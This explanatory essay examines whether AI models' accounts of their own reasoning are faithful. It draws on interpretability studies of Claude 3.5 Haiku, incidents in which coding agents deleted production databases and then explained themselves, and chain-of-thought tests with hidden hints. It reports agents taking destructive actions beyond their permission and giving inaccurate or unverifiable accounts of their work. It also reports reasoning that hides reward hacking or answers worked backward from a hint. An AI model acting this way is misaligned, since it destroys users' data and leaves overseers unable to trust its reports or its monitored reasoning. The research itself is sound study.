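The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. On the Dallas prompt, they turned the "Texas" features down and the "California" features up. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still contained "Dallas". If Haiku had relied only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced this answer. Similar swaps worked with other places, but the researchers had to add the features more strongly for places that were not US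 states.

If someone asked Haiku why it said Austin, "because Dallas is in Texas" would therefore be a faithful explanation, at least in part. But it might not be grounded, because people give the same explanation and a model could produce it from their writing without any access to its own "Texas" step. To test whether a model's explanations are grounded, we need a case where its method differs from the one people usually describe.

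### "Rabbit" before the line begins

For the second example, Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing most of the line and then choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense.

The important features were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these affected the words leading up to the end of the line. For example, the "rabbit" features promoted features for making a comparison, which helped to produce the word "like".

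When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", "green" became a likely ending. They tried this last change at other tokens too, and it worked only at the line break.

The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Haiku changed the whole line to suit the new ending, even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

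"Planning" here means that Haiku represents a later word before writing it, and that this representation affects the words leading up to it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder had no features for the words it planned in the other poems.

### What next-token training can produce

Training a model to predict one token at a time can lead it to prepare a word seven tokens ahead. Later positions use information computed at earlier ones, so when training adjusts the model to predict "rabbit" better, it also adjusts the computation at the line break. If a representation of "rabbit" there makes later tokens easier to predict, training strengthens it.

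Looking ahead also helps a model predict the words before the rhyme, because human poets often choose those words to lead up to the ending. It helps with ordinary prose too, where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word.

Developers train a model by scoring its predictions of the next token, but this doesn't limit the network to considering only the next word. The swap from Texas to California showed that the network isn't limited to repeating associations either. These experiments show that particular mechanisms operated on particular prompts, but Haiku also went through post-training, and they don't separate its effects from those of next-token training. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that found no evidence of planning in small models and only tentative signs that larger ones look ahead more.

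### Two routes to 95

Addition is easier to study than poetry because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues could plot every feature's activity on all of them. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, since pairs with the same total lie on a diagonal. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a grid of points.

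For "36+59=", the graph has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a total near 92. On the exact path, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for totals ending in 5. The paths then combine to promote 95. (The full graph also has a path of medium precision, which the simplified account leaves out.)

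Neither path gives the answer alone, because many numbers end in 5 and many are near 92. Together they give 95, which is only 3 away from 92, while the next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away. The rough path therefore replaces the carrying step in the school method. Adding the tens digits without a carry would give 8 and lead to 85, but the estimate near 92 rules that out.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such entries. A feature that reads directly from the two numbers receives one contribution from each, g(a) + h(b), and is active when the total is above zero. Suppose we wanted it to be active only for pairs that add up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) would be positive. Adding these and rearranging gives:

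[g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)] > 0

At least one bracket must then be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. The network has to recognise combinations of inputs first and then connect them to their totals.

Suppressing features in Haiku confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the feature for a total near 92 mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit. The 8 would make sense if Haiku had added the remaining 9 to itself, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, and Haiku answered 91. The experiment is better evidence that there are two paths than of exactly what each does when disturbed.

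The same features also work outside written sums. One text that activated the "6 plus 9" feature was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which Haiku had to predict the year next. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the reference is from 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998. This is hard to explain as a memorised answer to "36 + 59", since the sum never appears in the text.

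### The carried one

Lindsey and colleagues then gave Haiku the sum in a chat, asking for a one-word answer, and it replied 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They also traced the answer it gave in the chat, to check that it had not switched methods, and found the same features as before.

Part of Haiku's explanation is close to the truth. Haiku did combine 6 and 9, and this determined that the answer ended in 5. But the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the rough estimate and includes adding 3, 5 and a carried 1, a step that does not appear in the paths researchers found.

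Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to add and learns to explain addition through separate processes. Pretraining rewards it for predicting the correct digits of a sum, however it computes them. It learns to explain addition by predicting explanations that people wrote, which usually describe the method taught at school. The pretraining loss doesn't compare the model's explanation with the circuit it uses to add.

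If two models were trained on the same text, and one learned to carry while the other learned Haiku's method, both would probably say that they carried the one, because both would have been trained to predict the same explanations. The explanation would be faithful for only one of them, so we couldn't use it to tell which method a model had used. Post-training that relies on people's judgements of answers is unlikely to make the explanations faithful, because raters can see that an explanation describes addition correctly but not whether the model's circuit works that way.

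Even a model with good access to its own computation would have to turn several simultaneous processes into an ordered list of words. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that this mismatch is likely to persist in models of all sizes. In its example, a model asked for the square root of 144 might recall the fact, apply a procedure and match similar problems from training all at once, so an explanation that mentions only one of these would be incomplete. However, the mismatch doesn't explain Haiku's mistake, since the short sentence "I estimated the size and worked out the last digit" would have been much closer to what it did.

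### Clocks and carries in other models

The graphs are incomplete, so Haiku could have a carrying step that they don't show. Studies of other models with other methods provide a partial check.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) represent a number as a point on a helix. The helix combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Each circle works like a clock face. On the circle that repeats every 10, adding 1 moves the point 36 degrees, so all numbers ending in 6 are at the same angle.

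According to their "Clock" account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59 this would give:

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 and so on |

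The other rows are still useful because neighbouring numbers on the last row's circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, and a small error could turn 95 into 94. On the circle for 10 they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much less prone to error. This resembles Haiku's combination of a rough size and an exact last digit, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the features they found as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same method. They also found important features that circles cannot describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

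In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing activations with the values a fitted helix predicted, which restored much of the correct behaviour. They could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and they think the Clock may be one of several methods working together, particularly in Llama.

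These models produced the whole answer as one token. A model that writes one digit at a time has to write the first digit before it has dealt with the columns to the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models handle this by looking ahead a single column. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they carry and the answer starts with 4. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so they carry only if the ones column does. A model that looks only one column ahead has to guess between 3 and 4.

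Baeumel and colleagues calculated that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to what they measured for two 7-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma (97.1%) and Mistral (94.6%). But their calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, when 9 is the most common, coming from 10 of the 100 pairs of digits. With random digits the rule would be right about 95% of the time, so Gemma does somewhat better than the rule predicts.

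The location of the errors is better evidence. The researchers built a separate set of sums for each kind of carry. Both models did well when one column was enough to determine the carry, but were weak on the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9. Llama-3, which writes three digits per token, had the same weakness in six-digit sums at the boundary between tokens.

Larger models make similar mistakes on longer sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were wrong carries where a column added up to 9 or 10. Someone using the school method should find a carry from 10 no harder than one from 15, but a model that estimates whether the remaining digits are large enough to produce a carry would have the most trouble near the boundary between 9 and 10. Most errors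 by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, came from misaligning the digits.

Language models may still represent carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when a model adds several numbers, its representations of each answer digit subdivide according to the incoming carry. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) successfully trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B. He then tried to change a carry inside the model, using pairs of sums in which this should alter just one digit of the answer. One method produced the expected answer in 8 of 64 cases in the fully trained model, and another never did.

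So a model can contain information about the carry without using it as the school method would. Dalton notes that the interventions may also have been aimed at the wrong places. Transformers can learn explicit carrying in some conditions. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained only on multiplication learned to represent the carry when the numbers were suitably formatted. Its explanation for the difference is that the training data of large general models never forced them to carry systematically.

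A model can also write out the carry when it adds. Dalton looked at worked solutions by Olmo-3 and blocked later tokens from attending to particular statements. In the fully trained model, blocking a statement about a carry changed later predictions more than blocking a random statement. The written carry was therefore part of the computation, so an explanation that mentioned it could be faithful. Haiku answered in one word, so it had no written steps to use.

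### People can't explain 6 + 9 either

In Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?*, Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the Haiku study, says that "maybe humans don't really know how they do math in their heads either". Most adults know that 6 + 9 is 15 but can't say how they retrieved it. It seems unfair to expect Haiku to describe its features when we don't expect people to describe what their neurons do.

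This is a good reply to part of the criticism. Haiku's failure to mention its table entry for 6 and 9 is no worse than a person's failure to explain how they remember a fact. People are also unreliable about causes they could in principle have noticed, like the shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had affected their choice.

But this objection excuses Haiku for leaving out the lowest level of its arithmetic, but not for describing the wrong method. A person asked how they know that 6 + 9 is 15 will usually say they just know it, whereas Haiku described a series of steps, including one that apparently never happened. People can also often report the kind of steps that Haiku got wrong. Someone who carries a one has to keep it in mind for a moment, and someone who reasons that the answer is about 90 and ends in 5 can normally say so.

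Another possible defence is that Haiku treated the question as a request to show how the answer can be reached. A pupil who guesses correctly and is then asked for the working might do the same. In that case, carrying the one is a good justification of 95, but Haiku still phrased it as a report of what happened, which it wasn't.

This was one explanation of one sum by a small model from 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models may have better insight into their own workings. They also found features in Haiku that indicate whether it recognises a name, so it has some information about itself. But its explanation of 36 + 59 gives a user the wrong idea of what to check. Anyone who believes a model carries digits from right to left would expect it to handle 147 + 255 as easily as 147 + 293, which is wrong for Gemma and Mistral.

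## Agents that deleted data and then explained themselves

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and use outside services. When an agent does damage, its owner usually asks it why, and may decide what to fix based on the reply. Researchers have traced the computation behind Haiku's sum, but nobody has published such a trace for any of the following incidents, so we can only compare the agents' replies with ordinary records.

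### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live, or "production", database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched login details. It looked for an access code, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the code to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

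Crane had created the code for managing web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the deletion request without asking for confirmation, and the backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume. Some of PocketOS's customers could not find records for people arriving to collect cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway later recovered all the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

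Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. He treated the reply as testimony rather than his own speculation, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". The table lists the claims in order, omitting three items from the reply's closing list that repeat earlier sentences.

| The agent's claim | Where to check it | What Crane and Railway have published |
|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule, written in capitals, never to guess | Instructions, for the rule | Crane says the rules it cites fit the real ones |
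| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Nowhere | Nothing |
| It didn't verify this, check whether environments shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation | Log of its commands | Only the deletion request |
| Its rules forbid destructive git commands unless the user asks for them | Instructions | Crane says the rules it cites fit the real ones |
| Deleting a volume is the most irreversible action possible | Railway's records | Railway recovered the data |
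| Crane never asked it to delete anything | Transcript | Crane agrees |
| It decided alone to do this to "fix" the mismatch | Transcript, for "alone"; nowhere, for the purpose | The purpose fits the task |
| It should have asked first or found a safer solution | A judgement, not a report | – |
| It "violated every principle" it was given | Full instructions | The statement quotes two rules |
| It didn't understand what it was doing | Nowhere | Nothing |

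The claims about rules are the easiest to check, because the instructions were part of the text the model was processing. If the agent quoted them accurately, it had almost certainly received them. But it could read them again while writing its reply, so the quotations don't show what effect the rules had on its earlier deletion request.

The second rule is also narrower than the statement implies. It covers commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and not requests to delete a Railway volume. The agent argued that the rule applied because deleting a database is worse than the git commands the rule lists. That is a sensible reading, but we can't tell whether the agent reached it before the deletion or only afterwards.

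A log of the agent's commands would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation, but not whether the model had already learned the contents in training.

The agent's claims about its motive are harder to check. The deletion request contained the volume's ID but no reason. The model may have represented the volume as part of staging, it may not have represented which environment the volume belonged to at all, or it may have represented a risk to production and gone ahead. Any of these could have led to the same request. A note such as "this volume belongs to staging", written before the deletion, would be better evidence than "I guessed" written afterwards, but Crane's post doesn't include one. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

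The statement also never mentions the access code, which the agent had found on its own and needed for the deletion. Crane and Railway both treat the code's wide permissions as a major cause of the incident. An owner who relied on the statement alone would have learned about the agent's failings but not about the code, which any other program on the machine could have used in the same way.

### Replit, Grok and a folder of shortcuts

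In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit also deleted a live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to change nothing. The investor Jason Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his trial of the agent. The agent told him that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It also rated the deletion 95 out of 100 for severity.

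"Panicked" is another claim about motive that nobody could confirm from a log. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway and succeeded, as he wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY. According to a description quoted by the news site The Stack, Replit's rollback function reverses database changes, among other things. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim. The agent was wrong about something Lemkin could test, even though its confession may have sounded candid.

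Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had even less information to draw on when users asked about its brief suspension from the social network X in August 2025. It told some of them that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that it also blamed technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and users who had flagged incorrect answers. Gizmodo counted at least three contradictory explanations. Musk said that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

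Musk had an interest in playing down the genocide explanation, but he was probably right that Grok had no information about why its account was suspended. At PocketOS, the model's own forward passes produced the deletion request, but whatever led X to suspend Grok happened outside the model, so even perfect access to its own activations would not have revealed the reason. Unless the reason was in its instructions or in a reliable post it found, Grok could only generate likely explanations, and these varied between conversations. Contradictions like these are a useful warning sign. Consistent answers would have been weaker evidence that Grok had the real reason, since a model can produce the same plausible guess every time.

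An incident from September 2026 shows how useful an agent's report can be. A developer asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to repair some software using copies of his files, without touching the originals. The test folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location. When the agent cleared the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 of his working files in under two minutes. It then told him, "stop and read this. I broke something", according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which draws on his Reddit post. The post has since disappeared.

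That message described an event rather than a motive, so the developer could check it without trusting the agent's knowledge of itself. The developer could confirm the event by looking at the disk, and its cause by seeing where the junctions pointed.

### What an accusing question does

When Lemkin found the damage, he asked Replit's agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" He had already mentioned the deletion, its extent, the lack of permission and the freeze in his question. The agent said yes and then listed much the same points as its own faults.

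The question is part of the text that the model continues. A denial or an admission usually follows an accusation. Post-training tends to favour admission, because it teaches assistants to be agreeable and to take responsibility. Once the reply has begun with "Yes", a list of faults becomes likely, and each fault makes another more likely. In Lemkin's case the accusation was apparently true, but the same wording would have pushed the agent towards confessing even if a colleague had deleted the database.

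In *Do not yell at the language model*, written days after the Replit incident, Sean Goedecke argues that this effect builds up over a conversation. He thinks a model's earlier messages help set the character it plays later, so a model that has repeatedly admitted incompetence becomes more likely to make further mistakes. He infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin had kept pressing the agent until it admitted making things up. Goedecke offers no experiment, and his advice to correct mistakes briefly and move on is a rule of thumb. Still, Lemkin did ask the agent to write an apology, which presupposed that it had done something wrong.

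Accusations can also affect how convincing an explanation seems. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that models tend to agree with their users, which makes people more likely to accept explanations that fit what they already believe. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, then told him that he was right to be angry and that it had deleted them "through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. That explanation can satisfy an angry person, but it doesn't identify which command deleted the files.

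Crane says only that he asked the agent why it did it, an apparently neutral question. By then the conversation included the database deletion and a rule in capitals against guessing, and the agent opened its reply with that rule. Neutral wording removes one source of pressure to confess, but not the pressure from the earlier text. An investigator can measure that pressure by asking the agent the same question after a session in which it did nothing wrong. If it still confesses, its other confessions deserve little weight.

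### "Only more prediction"

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues more generally that such explanations can't be informative, however carefully the user words the question. A model asked to explain an output runs again and predicts more tokens. Sarkar says a true explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the output. If the model can't access this information while writing the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the model produces both in the same way.

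Sarkar calls models' explanations of their own output "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. In one of his examples, New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real, and it assured them that they were. Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin made a similar point after the Replit incident. In Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*, she says that apparent deception is often a model producing a response that "sounds appropriate based on the prompt".

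The argument is right that a fluent explanation is no evidence of access. But its conclusion depends on whether the "if" condition is true, and the fact that the explanation is a prediction doesn't settle that. Haiku's answer of 95 was also a prediction, and it carried information about 36 and 59 because the network had computed with those numbers. An explanation could likewise carry information about an earlier computation if some of that computation is still available to the network.

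A model can access its earlier activations through the stored keys and values, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed by planting a concept. Other researchers have tested whether a model uses its earlier activations to recognise an output as its own. Sarkar's premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about activations. It is much more defensible for training data, because the weights don't record the data's sources. Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat his argument but drop the "if" and state as fact that models lack access to the processes behind their outputs.

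*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) responds to critics like Sarkar by arguing that people can't trace the mechanism behind their answers either, as Lindsey did in defending Haiku's sum. That excuses an agent for not listing its activations, but Crane only needed to know whether the agent had thought the volume was a staging volume.

The PocketOS statement could have been grounded, but nothing published about the incident suggests that it was. The model could have written every sentence of it from the visible transcript and a general knowledge of how engineers apologise. To show that "I guessed" was grounded, researchers would have to keep the text the same, change what the model represented about the volume when it wrote the request, and see whether the later explanation changed. Crane could not do this, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. The keys and values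 stored when the model wrote the request might also have been gone by the time it explained itself, since coding tools can replace the earlier parts of a long session with a summary.

### What an investigator can use

An agent's confession can still suggest things to check. The PocketOS statement raises the possibility that staging and production shared a volume, which someone can look up. It also indicates that the agent had already been given the rules, so adding them again would be a poor remedy. Herrewijnen and colleagues say self-explanations can help with auditing and debugging, but are not enough on their own when agents act unsupervised and the stakes are high.

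Railway could use logs to identify what the statement had left out, namely the request, the access code behind it and what the code permitted. This helped with a disagreement between the two companies. Crane wrote that every Railway code gives full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones exist, but that this one covered the whole account and Railway's setup process had not made the choice obvious. He also explained that the backups had seemed to vanish because the request went through an old route that marked them as deleted along with the volume, although Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

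The companies based their repairs on facts like these. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and the company now applies the same delay to deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use. Replit began separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These changes would help whether or not the agents had guessed or panicked.

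A full record of the session wouldn't show the agent's motive either, but it would let Cursor or Anthropic test a proposed one. They could recreate the moment before the deletion in a harmless copy of the system and run the agent from there many times, labeling the volume as production in half of the runs. If the label prevented most of the deletions, a mistake about the environment would be a good explanation. If the agent deleted the volume just as often with the label, its explanation that "I guessed that it was only staging" would be hard to believe.

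## Answers changed by a hint that the written reasoning leaves out

Nobody could check whether the PocketOS agent had really guessed, because nobody knew what had caused its deletion request. Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying a cause themselves. They add a hint to a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

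People who want to know why a model gave an answer usually look at its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Companies train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write long chains of thought, and monitor them for signs of misbehaviour. A chain of thought is more likely to be accurate than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can draw on it while producing the answer. But it can still leave out what most influenced the answer.

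### One question, asked twice

Suppose a researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Mercury, (B) Earth, (C) Jupiter or (D) Mars. The model correctly answers C. The researcher asks again in a new conversation, adding that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is D. This time the model writes that Mars is small and therefore spins quickly, and answers D.

The prompts differ only in the sentence about the professor, so unless the answer changed at random, that sentence caused the change. It may not have been the only cause, since a model more confident in Jupiter might have kept that answer. But a explanation of why the answer is D has to mention the professor, and the written reasoning mentions only Mars.

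The researcher repeats this with hundreds of questions and keeps only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, because in the others there was no influence to acknowledge. The researcher then counts how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The hint points to a wrong option because a model that switched to the right one might simply have worked out the answer.

Some answers would change even without a hint, because models choose their words partly at random. With four options, there is a simple way to estimate how many. A model that drifts away from C by chance should land on A or B about as often, each, as on D. Let p be the share of answers that switch to the hinted option and q the share that switch to either of the other two. The fraction of hinted switches that the hint caused is then roughly:

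1 − q / (2p)

If 34 of 100 answers move to D and 8 move to A or B, about 4 of the 34 probably moved by chance, which leaves 30, or 88%. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 15 cases, the rate is 44% before the correction (15 of 34) and 50% after it (15 of 30). The estimate is rough, because a model that already alternated between Jupiter and Mars would move to D by chance more often than to A or B. Researchers can also drop questions on which the answers are too unstable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released OpenAI's test code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, including a filter that makes such estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

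### From 2023 to the first reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they biased prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others included worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The biases shifted the models' answers but never appeared in the written reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also didn't mention the position of the stockings.

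In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

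Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Rewarding correct outcomes increased acknowledgement of hints only modestly before the gains levelled off. In settings where training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its written reasoning included a mention of this less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the answer gives a model no direct incentive to mention where the answer came from.

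### Rates in 2026

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions from the same two sources. He set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and counted all 10,276 switches to the hinted option as influenced by the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, rather than just mentioning it.

By this standard, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young also used a looser method, which accepted any matching phrase and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

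| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Acknowledged, strict judge (%) | Acknowledged, looser method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A data tag lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

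The result in the professor's row depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases the strict judge found no sign in it that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A monitor that checked only whether the reasoning contained the word "professor" would have found hardly any problems.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints in Young's test, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. So neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Whether a hint is helpful may also matter. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests whose hints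 point to wrong answers could therefore overestimate how often a model acknowledges ordinary, useful information.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements, from August 2026 tests of 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Their hints resembled what an agent might find while working. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can see evidence of the user's politics. The evidence appears either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

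The researchers kept cases where the model took a side only when it had evidence of the user's politics. When the answer agreed with those politics, they checked whether the model wrote in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor the answer. All 15 models disclosed this less often when the evidence came from a tool output than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the user's preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

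Each question had only two sides, and the answers matched the user's politics in 43–58% of cases, depending on how the model received the evidence. Some matches may therefore have been coincidences, in which case the model had no influence to disclose. The results are less clear than a switch to one particular wrong option out of four, but they cover a situation that the older tests missed.

Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect the tailoring. Given one tailored and one untailored response, it would pick out the tailored one about 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by at most two percentage points.

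Comparable rates for the leading closed models are harder to find, because their full reasoning is usually not public. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that their visible reasoning mentioned hints 20.7% of the time, with 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates can't be compared with Young's, because they include questions where the hint didn't influence the answer and the reasoning had no need to mention it.

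### Working backwards from 4

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which trace an output back through a model's features, to show how a hint can shape written reasoning without being acknowledged in it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down to a whole number. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4.

Haiku had no calculator and no realistic way to compute that cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5, and gave the answer 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's suggested answer, 4, combined with the 5 that Haiku would multiply by next. Haiku had worked backward from the suggested answer to the cosine it needed, 4 / 5 = 0.8, and then presented the steps in the opposite order.

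If the number is in radians, its cosine is about 0.755 and the correct answer is 3. If it is in degrees, the cosine is about 0.92 and the correct answer is 4, as the user suggested. Haiku's intermediate step is wrong in both cases.

Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a similar question that used the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine. Haiku again wrote 0.8, but this time the graph showed it calculating the root. The two written solutions look equally sound, so a reader could not tell from the text that Haiku had calculated the square root but chosen the cosine's value to fit the hint.

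The next step of Haiku's solution used the 0.8, so deleting or changing that number could well have changed the answer. Haiku could therefore score well on a test of whether its reasoning affects its answer, even though the reasoning misrepresents where the 0.8 came from.

### Omission, invention and denial

A model can leave a hint out of its reasoning, give a false reason, or deny afterwards that it used the hint. The acknowledgement rates measure only the first of these. If a model answers "Mars" and mentions the planet's small size, the size may have influenced the answer even though the professor's hint decided it. The explanation would then be incomplete rather than invented.

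Researchers need to know more about what happened to show that a reason is false. The graph provides that information for Haiku. Contradictory answers can also provide it, without a planted hint. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one Indian film came out later than another, and "yes" again when the films are swapped. The same release dates can't support both answers. A tendency to say "yes" would explain both answers better than any reasons about dates that the model gave.

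Yang and colleagues also show an example in which the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote in its reasoning that it had guessed, then gave the user a seemingly careful argument for option C. Users who see only the final answer would miss this. Using a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. He interprets this as suppression, but final answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap doesn't show that models selectively omit mentions of hints.

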